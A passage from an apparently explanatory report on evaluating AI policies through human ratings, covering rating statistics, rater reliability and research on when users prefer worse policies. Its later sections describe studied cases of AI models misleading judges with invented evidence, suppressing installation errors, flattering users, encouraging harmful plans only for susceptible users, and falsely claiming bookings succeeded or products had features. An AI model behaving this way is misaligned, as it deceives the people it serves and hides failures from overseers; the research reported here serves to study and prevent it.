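where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and β is how much a player's performance varies from one attempt to the next. After each comparison, the winner's estimate goes up and the loser's goes down, and the change is larger for players whose skill is still uncertain. The 2021 proposal planned to use these uncertainties to choose the most informative pair to compare next, and to stop once the ranking was reasonably stable. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *BEDD*, which publishes the comparisons for other researchers to use, prefer TrueSkill to Elo because it reports this uncertainty and can handle comparisons of more than two players.

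No model can make up for too little data when two policies are close. Let p be the true share of comparisons that the better policy wins, leaving out draws. To have an 80% chance of detecting that p isn't 50%, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, one needs roughly

n = (1.96·0.5 + 0.84·√(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

| True win rate | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 70% | 47 |
| 60% | 190 |
| 55% | 780 |
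| 52% | 4,900 |

The BASALT comparisons took 273 hours of human work, or a little over five minutes each. At that pace, distinguishing a win rate of 55% from 50% would take about 70 hours. If 44% of the answers were draws, as they were for the animal pen task, it would take about 125 hours.

The formula also assumes that all answers are independent, but answers from the same person tend to be similar. If each judge gives ten answers with a correlation of 0.1 between them, the required number of answers is 1 + 9·0.1 = 1.9 times as high, or about 1,500 instead of 780. Using more judges with fewer answers each reduces this problem. For the robot hands, 500 trials are enough to establish what the five judges preferred, but they are weak evidence of what people in general prefer.

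### Choosing between chatbots

Public chatbot arenas run this kind of tournament on a website. A visitor types a request, two unnamed language models answer side by side, and the visitor votes for one or declares a tie. A Bradley-Terry model then turns the votes into a ranking. The judges are real users with their own questions, which is a major advantage over hired raters. But the ranking depends on who visits and what they ask. A vote on one answer also doesn't show how well a longer conversation would have gone.

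The position of an answer can affect the vote. Suppose two models are equally good, but visitors choose the answer on the left 55% of the time. A website that always puts the same model on the left will give it a 55% win rate, and 780 votes will probably make this look like a real difference. Studies usually correct for this by varying the order, which stops the bias from favouring one model. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) had six people judge answers to coding requests on behalf of described users, and randomised the order for half of the assignments. Even when the order varies, votes that depend on position add noise and move the better model's win rate towards 50%.

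Length and formatting are harder to correct for because they belong to the answers. A common method adds them to the model as separate terms:

log-odds that X beats Y = s_X − s_Y + b·(length of X's answer − length of Y's answer)

The coefficient b comes from comparing votes where the difference in length was large with votes where it was small. Suppose X wins 60% of votes, which is a log-odds of 0.41, and its answers are 100 words longer. If b is 0.003 per word, length accounts for 0.30 of that. The remaining 0.11 corresponds to a win rate of only 53%. Similar terms can cover headings, lists and bold text. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, adjusting for style showed that a policy's apparent improvement came from the way its answers looked.

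Correcting for length can also remove a real advantage, if people vote for longer answers because they include a step that the shorter ones leave out. The corrected score estimates how the models would compare if their answers were equally long, but users get the answers at their actual length.

*Substance over Style* (Srinivas, Xu and colleagues, 2025) asked people to judge whole conversations. Each of 31 participants chose a topic that mattered to them, such as sleep or fitness, and discussed it with five versions of a coaching chatbot in random order. Every conversation began with the same sentence. Participants rated each coach after talking to it and ranked all five at the end.

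Two "facilitative" coaches, which asked about the person's situation before recommending anything, together received 68% of the first-place rankings. One followed a method based on interviews with professional coaches, and the other had simpler instructions. The interview-based coach ranked first or second for 61% of participants and the simpler one for 58%, a difference of one person.

Which version scored higher also depended on the question. The expert version averaged 66% on substance, such as understanding the person's goal and giving relevant advice, compared with 52% for the simpler one. The simpler version led by 57% to 44% on style, including length, tone and empathy. Srinivas and colleagues note that the overall ranking matches the one on substance, and suggest that substance matters more to users.

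### When judges disagree

People sometimes disagree with their own earlier judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of chatbot answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. They did so 74% of the time when they had first called one answer much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better. The researchers then tested their models only on the clear preferences.

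People's inconsistency limits how well any other measure can match their reports. Suppose each person has a stable preference between two answers and reports it correctly with probability q, making independent mistakes. Two reports from the same person then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is 68% when q is 80%. At that q, even a measure that always identified the stable preference would match a single report only 80% of the time.

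Different people add further disagreement because some are stricter than others. Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026), in *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, collected 1,053 ratings of 200 conversations in which one person recommended films to another. Crowd workers read the transcripts and answered 18 questions about each. When the analysis ignored who had given each rating, the reliability of a single rating was zero for 17 of the 18 questions. The researchers then estimated how strict each rater was:

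rating = overall average + conversation effect + rater effect + noise

This showed that the raters did partly agree on which conversations were better. The reliability of a single rating, meaning the share of its variance that comes from the conversation, was 0.30 for satisfaction and 0.12 for how human the recommender seemed. Averaging the ratings of k people raises a reliability of r to

k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

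With about five raters per conversation, satisfaction reached 0.69 and humanness 0.41. Reaching 0.75, which Müller and colleagues call good, would take seven raters for satisfaction and 22 for humanness. Asking more questions is a poor substitute for adding raters, since many of the 18 answers rose and fell together. People apparently formed one general impression and applied it to everything, which is called a halo effect.

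### Users against outside raters

Outside raters can agree with each other and still misjudge what the user thought. Ferreira, Tavares and colleagues (2026), in *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution*, studied a voice assistant that guides people through recipes and home repairs. They took 100 conversations that users had rated from 1 to 5, with 20 at each level, and had three annotators rate the transcripts from the user's perspective. They counted ratings of 1 and 2 as negative and the rest as positive.

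| | Agreement | Fleiss' κ |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators with each other | 80% | 0.59 |
| Annotators with users | 61% | 0.22 |

The last column corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two people answering at random would agree about half the time here, so 61% agreement isn't much better than guessing. Ferreira and colleagues attribute the gap to stricter annotators, who gave an average rating of 2.7, compared with 3.4 from users. But 3.4 is the average over all rated conversations. In a sample with equal numbers of conversations at each user rating, the users' average is 3.0, so the difference in strictness is about 0.3. The low correlation of 0.24 between the two sets of ratings is better evidence that users and annotators disagree, because a difference in strictness alone wouldn't lower it much.

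A likely reason is that the user knows things the transcript leaves out, such as whether the cake rose. Logs of behaviour are also a poor substitute for the user's judgement. Ferreira and colleagues tested 39 features of the conversations, and none had a correlation above 0.26 with the users' ratings. The ratings themselves are limited, since users rated only about one conversation in six, mostly as very good or very bad.

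Studies commonly tell outside raters to imagine that they are the user. Müller and colleagues did this, as did *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025), which collected users' own impressions separately because it was unclear whether theirs or the outsiders' would better reflect users' preferences. Ferreira and colleagues gave much the same instruction and still found little agreement between raters and users. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), annotators guessed which of two systems a user would find more satisfying, or said that they were about the same. Two annotators agreed on only 47% of 175 pairs, or 65% when neither called it a tie. Language models acting as judges agreed with the annotators 59% of the time, which is higher than the annotators' overall agreement with each other. This suggests that a model can substitute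 for an outside rater, but it doesn't show that either judges as the user would.

Srinivas and colleagues compared users' feedback on the coaches with that of health experts and a language model, and found significant disagreement among the three. The language model agreed reasonably well with users on objective questions but poorly on subjective ones. Experts may be better judges of whether advice about sleep is sound, but they are outsiders to the conversation, and the user knows whether it helped.

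### Testing a reward against a person's ranking

Asking people to judge every new policy is expensive. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* proposes asking a person once to rank a set of recordings, and then checking how well any reward function reproduces the ranking. The result is the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient:

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)·(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward function rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward function, and Y₀ is the number tied only for the person. The coefficient is 1 for perfect agreement and −1 for a complete reversal.

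For the three destinations, each of the two learned rewards gets one pair in three wrong, so both score (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. The method also allows gambles, so we can add the shuttle that goes to A or C with equal probability. The user ranks the four options A, B, shuttle, C. Learned reward 1 ranks them A, shuttle, C, B, which gets two of six pairs wrong and still scores 0.33. Learned reward 2 ranks them B, A, shuttle, C, which gets one pair wrong and scores 0.67. Adding the shuttle gives the two rewards different scores, which shows how much the score depends on the items the person ranks. In the food-and-water grid that Booth and colleagues used, scores from 12 varied recordings closely tracked those from 1,200, but a larger environment may need more recordings.

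No true reward is needed, and shaping doesn't change the score if the recordings start from the same situations. But a reward function can match every ranking and still give too much reward to behaviour that none of the recordings contain, as Mirage did in the maze.

Two small studies tested whether the coefficient helps people choose or write rewards. In the first, 11 practitioners repeatedly chose between two reward functions for the food-and-water grid. They picked the one that trained better agents in 65% of choices without the coefficient and 93% with it. The "expert" ranking behind the coefficient came from the coded task score, so the study didn't test whether a person's own ranking would work as well.

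In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), one of the researchers compared 148 pairs of clips from Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task. Eleven other practitioners then adjusted eight reward weights to match those preferences. Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts when the practitioners could see the coefficient, and in 20% when they couldn't. The groups had only six and five members, with standard errors of 18 and 20 percentage points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The study evaluated the agents by a coded success rate and didn't ask the researcher who had compared the clips whether the landings were good.

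Other researchers have since used the coefficient without any human ranking. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* uses it to compare learned rewards with the coded reward of each environment, so the coefficient again measures how well a method recovers that reward.

### What a coded reward misses

In the BASALT waterfall task, GoUp made waterfalls almost as reliably as the human players, so a program that only checked for a waterfall would have rated them about equal. The judges also answered questions about where the waterfall was and how good the picture looked, and GoUp did much worse than the humans on both. In the cave task, GoUp often failed to find a cave but moved sensibly towards places likely to have one. Milani and colleagues infer that GoUp's cave recognition may be limiting its performance, which they couldn't have learned from a count of failures alone.

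The judges increasingly preferred the robot hands' new policies, but the coded success rate on the familiar tasks fell from 55% to 47%. Ding and colleagues also tried to get natural movement by coding penalties for force and energy. On the four tasks where they compared the approaches, average success was 45% with these penalties and 69% with the reward learned from people, and the hands with coded penalties never opened a bottle. But the judges had said only which movement looked more human-like. If asked which policy they would rather use, they might not have accepted eight more failures in every hundred attempts.

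A coded reward can depend on things a viewer can't see. Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty for large joint forces from the standard rewards for their simulated robots, because people can't see those forces in a video. Viewers could therefore give excellent ratings to a robot that was wearing out its joints.

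## When do users rate a worse policy higher?

Users can overrate a policy because the damage it does is hidden, like the wear on the robot's joints. They can also overrate a policy with visible faults if they like it for something other than its quality, such as agreeing with them. Better tools for finding errors can help with hidden damage, but they may not help when users like the fault.

Both problems are worse than ordinary rating noise because a system trained on ratings will tend to make more of the errors people miss and give more of the flattery they like. The gap between rating and quality can therefore grow with training.

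### Wrong answers that people accept

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how RLHF changes both people's approval and the correctness of what they approve. (A different Wen and colleagues reversed the labels in reward models' training data.) In one task, a language model answered a question about a long story by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The 35 judges, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could consult the story and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote programs to solve difficult coding problems. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own test inputs.

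The judges earned more for correct decisions and didn't know whether an output came from before or after RLHF. The researchers checked correctness independently of the judges. Three to five people with no time limit had determined the correct answers to the story questions, and each coding problem came with an average of about 34 tests. The table shows results for 250 questions per task. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

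| Task | Source of the training reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | Votes from a chatbot arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Stories | Judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs | The two simplest tests for each problem | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

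Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness hardly changed. If the true reward is 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one, regret stayed about the same while user-judged quality improved. In the second row, the judges ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, more than the 50% expected from random guessing.

Before RLHF, the arguments for wrong answers were often easy to dismiss. One argument started by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other. After RLHF, the arguments were more consistent, and judges found their invented evidence more convincing. The wrong programs became harder to read, so the judges relied more on testing them. One wrong program passed all four tests that a judge wrote for it but only 26.8% of the full set. If the judge had drawn four tests at random from the full set, the program would have passed all four about 0.5% of the time. People apparently write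 predictable tests, and a program can pass those without solving the problem.

### What the training left out

The models in this experiment had only 7 billion parameters and are now old, but how they were trained matters even more than their age. For *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the experiment's code and found that the policy saw only the beginning of each story during training. In 86% to 88% of cases, that part didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model never saw the story at all. Neither had much chance of learning which answers were right, but the policy could still learn to argue more persuasively. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the policy gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. The truncation was milder in the programming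 task, where about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short.

The critics then repeated the training for the first row of the table, but used the full stories and a newer model, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. Access to the full story therefore seems to explain most of the improvement.

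Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the study with human judges. The original researchers told them that limited information was part of the design, since real evaluators also judge without seeing everything. Many evaluators do, but a developer who wanted correct answers would presumably let the policy read the story.

The critique makes the experiment weak evidence that normal RLHF has this effect, or at least that the effect is this large. It does less damage to the result about the judges, who did have the full story and still accepted many more wrong answers from the trained policy. This shows that people can rate a policy higher even when it isn't right more often.

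### A failure that leaves no trace

The judges of the stories could in principle have found every error. But users often see only part of what a system did, and then they can't be sure of finding every error, however carefully they look. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse an example of this in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. An assistant first installs a graphics driver, which always works, and may then try to install a program called CUDA, which sometimes fails. The user sees only a log. The assistant can run the CUDA installation normally, so that any error appears in the log, or it can suppress error messages.

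The table uses the paper's values, with a penalty of 1 for hiding a failure. If only the driver appears in the log, the assistant may never have tried to install CUDA, or it may have tried, failed and suppressed the error. If the user thinks these are equally likely, the user values such a log at the average of 1 and −5, which is −2.

| What happened | True value | What the log shows | Value to the user who reads it |
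|---|---|---|---|
| Both installed | 11 | Two successes | 11 |
| CUDA failed, error shown | −4 | One success, one error | −4 |
| CUDA failed, error suppressed | −5 | One success | −2 |
| CUDA not attempted | 1 | One success | −2 |

If the CUDA installation works half the time, an assistant that shows errors is worth 0.5·11 + 0.5·(−4) = 3.5 on average, and the user values it correctly. An assistant that suppresses errors is worth 0.5·11 + 0.5·(−5) = 3, but appears to the user to be worth 0.5·11 + 0.5·(−2) = 4.5. The user therefore rates the worse assistant higher, and an assistant trained on those ratings will learn to suppress errors.

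With these numbers, even a suspicious user rates suppressing errors higher, as long as they give a hidden failure a probability below 5/6. Too much suspicion creates a different problem. Suppose the installation works only 10% of the time, so that the best policy is to install the driver and stop, which is worth 1. A user who is 90% sure that a short log hides a failure values that log at −4.4, so stopping looks worse to them than trying to install CUDA with errors showing, which is worth only −2.5. The assistant therefore learns to attempt an installation that will probably fail, to show that it has hidden nothing.

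Lang and colleagues call the first behaviour deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. They prove that when training on such ratings favours a policy that isn't truly the best over one that is, the favoured policy shows at least one of the two. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same log, and that the user doesn't know the assistant's policy, which users of a new system usually don't. A user who knew that this assistant always tries to install CUDA and suppresses errors would treat every short log as a failure, and the ratings would be right on average.

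### Answers that people like too much

A user can read every word of a flattering answer and still prefer it to a better one. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first checked how often language models tell people that they acted rightly. They took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but 11 language models endorsed the person's actions in 51% of cases on average. In one example from the study, reported by The Decoder, somebody had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home. OpenAI's GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and blamed the park.

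Three experiments with 2,405 participants then tested how such answers affect people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or agreed with the forum that it was wrong. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The table compares people who got the flattering version with those who got the critical one.

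| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying the tone | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, varying the stated author | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Chat about a real conflict | 800 | +25% | −10% |

People rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the flattering system more and were about 13% more inclined to use it again. Some described it as "objective" or "fair" when it was only repeating their own view. Cheng and colleagues released a first version of the paper in October 2025 and published it in *Science* in March 2026.

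Whether users rated a worse policy higher depends on who was right in the conflict. The forum's verdict provides a standard for the imagined conflicts, though it reflects the views of the forum's members. The real conflicts had no such verdict, so some participants may have deserved the support they got. The experiments also compared only endorsement with disapproval, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. An honest but more tactful reply might have lowered the ratings less.

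OpenAI ran into the same problem with an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which it began releasing on 24 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that its training included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

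Before the release, OpenAI let a small number of users try the model, and they seemed to like it. The model also did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured flattery. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and now calls that the wrong decision. By Sunday 27 April it had seen enough problems to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

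OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment and gives no figures for how much each change contributed, so it isn't certain that the thumbs ratings were the main cause. It is clearer why the launch test failed. It tracked ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, all of which can go up when users enjoy being flattered. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's first statement, in which the company said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

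### Different behaviour for different users

A policy can also learn to behave badly only with the users who will reward it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, users talked to the model as they would to a therapist, and some wanted encouragement to do something harmful, such as taking drugs or stealing. When all the simulated users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to give it within a few rounds of training, although almost all its answers had been unproblematic at first.

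The researchers then made only 2% of the users susceptible in this way. The model learned to recognise them from descriptions suggesting they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. It encouraged their harmful plans but still gave everyone else sensible advice. Average ratings can't reveal this, because the susceptible users are satisfied too. Someone who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none with a susceptible user. Standard tests for flattery and offensive language found no difference from the original model.

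In another setting, similar to the software installation, users asked the model to book a ticket, and the booking tool returned an error that only the model could see. Users tended to give a thumbs-down when they heard about the error. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of travelling.

Because all of these users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues call one of their settings unrealistic, the study can't show how many real users would reward harmful encouragement. It does show that such users could affect what a model learns even if they were rare. The researchers found similar effects in newer models with up to 27 billion parameters. Carroll, who helped lead this study, is also one of the critics of Wen and colleagues. Those critics don't dispute that training on user ratings creates an incentive to mislead.

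### When ratings track quality

Judges don't have to be accurate to rank two policies correctly. Suppose a policy answers correctly with probability c. Judges approve a correct answer with probability t and a wrong one with probability f. Then

approval = c·t + (1 − c)·f

If t and f are the same for both policies, the difference in their approval is

(c₂ − c₁)·(t − f)

The better policy gets the higher rating as long as judges approve correct answers more often than wrong ones. If judges approve 70% of correct answers (t) and 30% of wrong ones (f), they make a lot of mistakes, but a policy that is right more often still gets the higher rating if enough of them vote.

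Training on ratings can change how often users approve when the policy is right (t) and when it is wrong (f), which makes approval an unreliable way to compare policies before and after training. With t at 70% and f at 30%, a policy that is right half the time has an approval rate of 0.5·70% + 0.5·30% = 50%. Suppose training raises f to 48%, about the same as in the programming experiment, and leaves t unchanged. Approval then rises to 59% if the policy is still right half the time, and it would still be 50% if the policy were right only 9% of the time. Flattery can also lower t, because people give less credit to justified criticism.

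Ratings track quality if the link between what people rate and what matters holds when a policy is optimised for high ratings. This is most likely when doing the task is easier than appearing to do it. For a simulated robot, faking a backflip on video is probably harder than doing one. In the training with shortened stories, however, the policy usually couldn't work out the right answer but could still produce a convincing argument. The assistant that installs software can hide a failure with a single command.

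*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) shows that a language model can also switch abruptly between answers that get nearly the same reward, like the robot that changed sides around an obstacle. If judges can't distinguish a correct program from a wrong one that passes their tests, a slight preference for shorter programs could determine which one the model writes. Xu proves that a bonus for varied choices, like that of the entropy-regularised demonstrator, prevents such jumps, but the resulting policy is more random and gives up some reward.

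### More time and better judges

Three minutes may be too short to judge an argument about a long story. Wen and colleagues didn't vary the time limits, so they can't show how much more time would help. Within the existing limits, judges spent an average of 558 seconds on the programs written after training, compared with 540 on the earlier ones, and wrote slightly more tests, but their error rate still rose by 14 points.

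Enough time presumably does help, since the right answers in the experiment came from people without a time limit. But getting those answers took three to five readers per question, which is a lot of work to repeat for every new policy. More time also can't make up for missing information. One of the reward models was trained on the choices of judges who had no time limit but, according to Chandna and colleagues, couldn't read the whole story. Training on that reward model raised the error rate by 15.6 points, compared with 7.4 for the one based on arena votes. The reward models also lacked the story, so this isn't a clean comparison. Similarly, a user with unlimited time still couldn't tell from the installation log whether an error had been suppressed.

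The evidence on expertise is similarly indirect. The judges of the programs were experienced, and the researchers had dropped 10 of the 20 people they hired, for reasons such as carelessness or cheating. The remaining judges still accepted nearly half of the trained model's wrong programs. Stronger programmers might have done better, but the study didn't compare judges of different ability. In OpenAI's case, the experts noticed something the test users had missed, but they were more worried about changes in tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported flattery. Their doubts were a reason to investigate, but they weren't a measurement that could be compared with the user ratings.

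### Tools and AI assistance

The right tool can make a large difference when an error can be checked. The incorrect program passed all four tests that a judge wrote, but three tests drawn at random from the full set would have caught it about 98% of the time. For such a program, the choice of tests matters much more than the number the judge writes, though someone first has to write a good enough full set.

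Language models can also help judges by criticising answers, writing tests or debating each other. Wen and colleagues point out that most research on these methods hadn't covered subtle, misleading errors. They instead tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. A similar detector had scored 99.3%, where guessing scores 50%, at finding flawed programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them. On the programs from the RLHF experiment, the best version was hardly better than guessing. A tool that detects errors a model was deliberately trained to make may therefore miss errors that training produces by accident.

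Williams and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to filter out harmful conversations before the model trained on them. This often reduced harmful behaviour, but none of the four versions of the filter was clearly the best. In the booking task, the filter stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to discourage people from booking instead, which is harder to recognise as a failure. Mixing in standard safety training data was less effective. Even when it made up 75% of the data, it didn't reduce harm in the therapy conversations much, though it improved the model's scores on the standard tests.

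The AI judge recognised harmful answers well in therapy conversations and in political discussions where the model agreed with extreme opinions. It was less reliable for bookings and for advice that left out risks. So an outside judge may be more useful against flattery, which anyone who isn't being flattered can see, than against errors that look like ordinary conversation. But outside judges, whether human or AI, are often wrong about what the user needed.

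Warnings don't seem to protect people against flattery. Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply came from an AI system and others that a person had written it. People trusted the supposed AI less and gave it lower ratings, but flattery changed their view of the conflict by about as much in both groups. A neutral, machine-like tone didn't reduce the effect either.

Another approach is to correct the ratings for what the user couldn't see. In simulations of software installation, Lang and colleagues gave the learning method an exact model of what the user would believe after reading each log. The method found the best policy in three of four cases where ordinary RLHF had failed, though they attribute one of the three to luck. In the remaining case, a successful installation looked the same whether or not the assistant would have suppressed an error, so the ratings couldn't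 determine the value of each kind of success separately. With real users, the method would also need to know their beliefs, which are hard to measure. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors about those beliefs lead to only small errors in the learned values, provided the ratings leave no such ambiguity.

### Keeping ratings out of training

If optimising for ratings makes them a poor measure of quality, developers could train on something else and use ratings only to evaluate the result. Wen and colleagues tested part of this idea by training on true correctness and then asking people to judge the outputs for 160 of the questions. The policies were right more often, and the share of wrong outputs that judges accepted rose much less than with the imperfect rewards. For the programs, the judges' confidence also became a better guide to whether their judgments were right.

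The ratings still didn't track quality well, and approval rose only slightly or even fell although the policies had improved. For the stories, training had rewarded the right choice but not a good explanation, so the explanations were often unconvincing and many judges said they weren't sure. Keeping ratings out of training removed most of the pressure to mislead people, but the judges could still miss an improvement.

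Collecting fresh ratings from people whose answers weren't used in training also isn't enough. It protects against a policy that has learned the quirks of particular raters, but new raters may share the original raters' weakness. The people in OpenAI's launch test, for example, seem to have liked the flattery that earlier users' ratings had probably helped produce.

Choosing between finished policies is also a form of optimisation. OpenAI often tests many small changes separately and combines those that look good, and each of the main changes in the April update had looked beneficial by itself. Suppose a developer picks the best-rated of 20 versions, where flattery and quality vary equally and affect the ratings equally. If flattery is unrelated to quality, it acts like the independent noise in a reward model's scores, and only about half of the apparent improvement is real. Quality still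 improves, but the developer can't use the ratings to separate the real improvement from the effect of flattery. OpenAI has since said that it will add tests for flattery and hold back a release over concerns about a model's behaviour, even if users in the launch test like it.

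## Does it matter when the user is asked?

The users in OpenAI's launch test presumably judged the flattering model before they had seen the results of much of its advice, and some might have rated it differently a month later. For example, someone who asks a shop's chatbot which TV to buy can tell during the chat whether the answers are clear and polite. Just after the chat, they also know which TV they have chosen. They find out whether the advice was right only once they have the TV at home.

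For some tasks, waiting to ask the user adds nothing. Someone who watches a simulated robot do a backflip has seen everything that matters, and would only remember it less well a month later. Advice is different because most of its value depends on what people do with it, and people do seem to act on it. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised language models, cites work by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following an AI system's advice on health, careers and relationships after talking to it for 20 minutes.

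### Rating an expectation

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that users who rate advice before they know the outcome are rating their own expectations. In simplified form:

rating before the outcome = Σ b(s)·U(s)

average rating after the outcome = Σ P(s)·U(s)

The sums are over the possible outcomes s of the user's decision, and U(s) is what each outcome is worth to the user. P(s) is the outcome's actual probability, and b(s) is the probability the user gives it after the conversation. A chatbot can change b(s) just by making a claim about a TV, without changing what the TV can do.

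In one of their simulated conversations, a customer wants the cheapest TV that plays 3D films. TV B plays them and costs $1,475. TV C costs $953, but the shop has no data on whether it plays them. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings told the customer that C plays 3D films, and the customer chose C. A chatbot trained on ratings made in hindsight said that C's 3D support was unspecified and recommended B.

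Suppose a TV is worth $2,000 to the customer if it plays 3D films and $600 if it doesn't, and there is a 20% chance that C plays them.

| Advice | Gain the customer expects | Gain once the TV is at home |
|---|---|---|
| "Buy B, because C may not play 3D" | $525 | $525 |
| "Buy C, it plays 3D" | $1,047 | −$353 (80% chance) or $1,047 (20% chance) |

If ratings follow gains, the second chatbot gets the better rating just after the chat. Its customers lose $73 on average, so the first chatbot gets the better average rating later. The false claim raised b from 20% to 100% and the expected gain from C by $1,120, while P stayed the same. Training on immediate ratings therefore favours the claim whether or not it is true.

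The chatbot misleads the customer about the future, and the customer's own decision causes the loss, whereas the software assistant that suppressed error messages hid what it had already done.

Later ratings can be misleading in the opposite direction. If people compare the outcome with what they expected, a customer might be angrier about a bad TV after a glowing recommendation than after a cautious one. A chatbot could then improve its ratings by promising too little.

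### Simulating the outcome

Liang and colleagues simulate the outcome and show it to whoever gives the rating, because making people buy bad TVs to collect their ratings would be slow and unfair. In their shopping task, a customer chooses among three products, each with a price and eight features. Only the chatbot can see the features. The true reward, which they call true utility, is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that lacks the required feature. For buying a product that has it, the reward is the price of the cheapest such product divided by the price paid.

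A larger language model, Llama 3.1 70B, simulated the customer. It exchanged messages with the chatbots of two shops, chose what to buy and picked the shop that had served it better. In the hindsight condition, it received information about the outcome before comparing the shops, such as whether the purchase met the requirement. In a separate check, 30 people judged each of ten scenarios, and the majority preferred the same shop as the model in all ten.

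They then trained small, now old, language models on these judgements. Llama 2 7B, trained with PPO on immediate feedback, reached an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its true utility was −0.71. Using hindsight feedback instead lowered the rating to 0.41 but raised the true utility to 0.18. Results were similar for chatbots that recommended restaurants and courses.

The simulated outcomes don't have to be perfectly accurate. When the chatbot's own small model simulated them, true utility was still 0.12. The simulator can work without seeing the conversation, so the chatbot can't improve the simulated outcome by lying about a product. The chatbot could still learn to recommend products that the simulator overrates, much as a policy exploits errors in a reward model.

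Liang and colleagues also prove a limit on what people miss by seeing only the first N steps after the interaction. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the difference in value between two policies can be wrong by at most

γ^(N+1) / (1 − γ)

With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the later steps that people don't see have a total discounted weight of 9 if they see none, about 1.1 if they see 20 and 0.05 if they see 50. With γ = 0.99, the total is 99 if they see none and still about 60 if they see 50. So a short look ahead may reveal little about choices whose consequences last for years, such as a career change.

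### Two ratings within five minutes

In the human study, 200 people each shopped with one of two chatbots, using questions and answers written in advance. They rated the service after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everybody rated the service again, and buyers could return the product. The researchers call the share of returns the regret rate, which differs from regret in the sense of lost reward.

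| Chatbot trained on | Immediate rating (1 to 5) | Rating in hindsight (1 to 5) | True utility | Returned the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Simulated hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The two chatbots received similar immediate ratings, while the later ratings agree with true utility. Immediate ratings correlated with true utility among people who used the chatbot trained on hindsight, but not significantly among those who used the other. This fits the view that immediate ratings are more informative when nobody has optimised the system for them.

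The median participant finished in just under five minutes, and nobody took a TV home. The researchers also told participants which feature they needed, so the study shows how people react to learning that a purchase fails an assigned requirement. They may react differently to living with a disappointing purchase. Customers who bought nothing got no new information, so their second ratings couldn't reflect a suitable product that the chatbot had failed to mention. Encouragingly, though, the ratings changed because of new information, so a system that can reveal the relevant facts at once doesn't need to wait months for a better-informed rating.

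### Good advice and good luck

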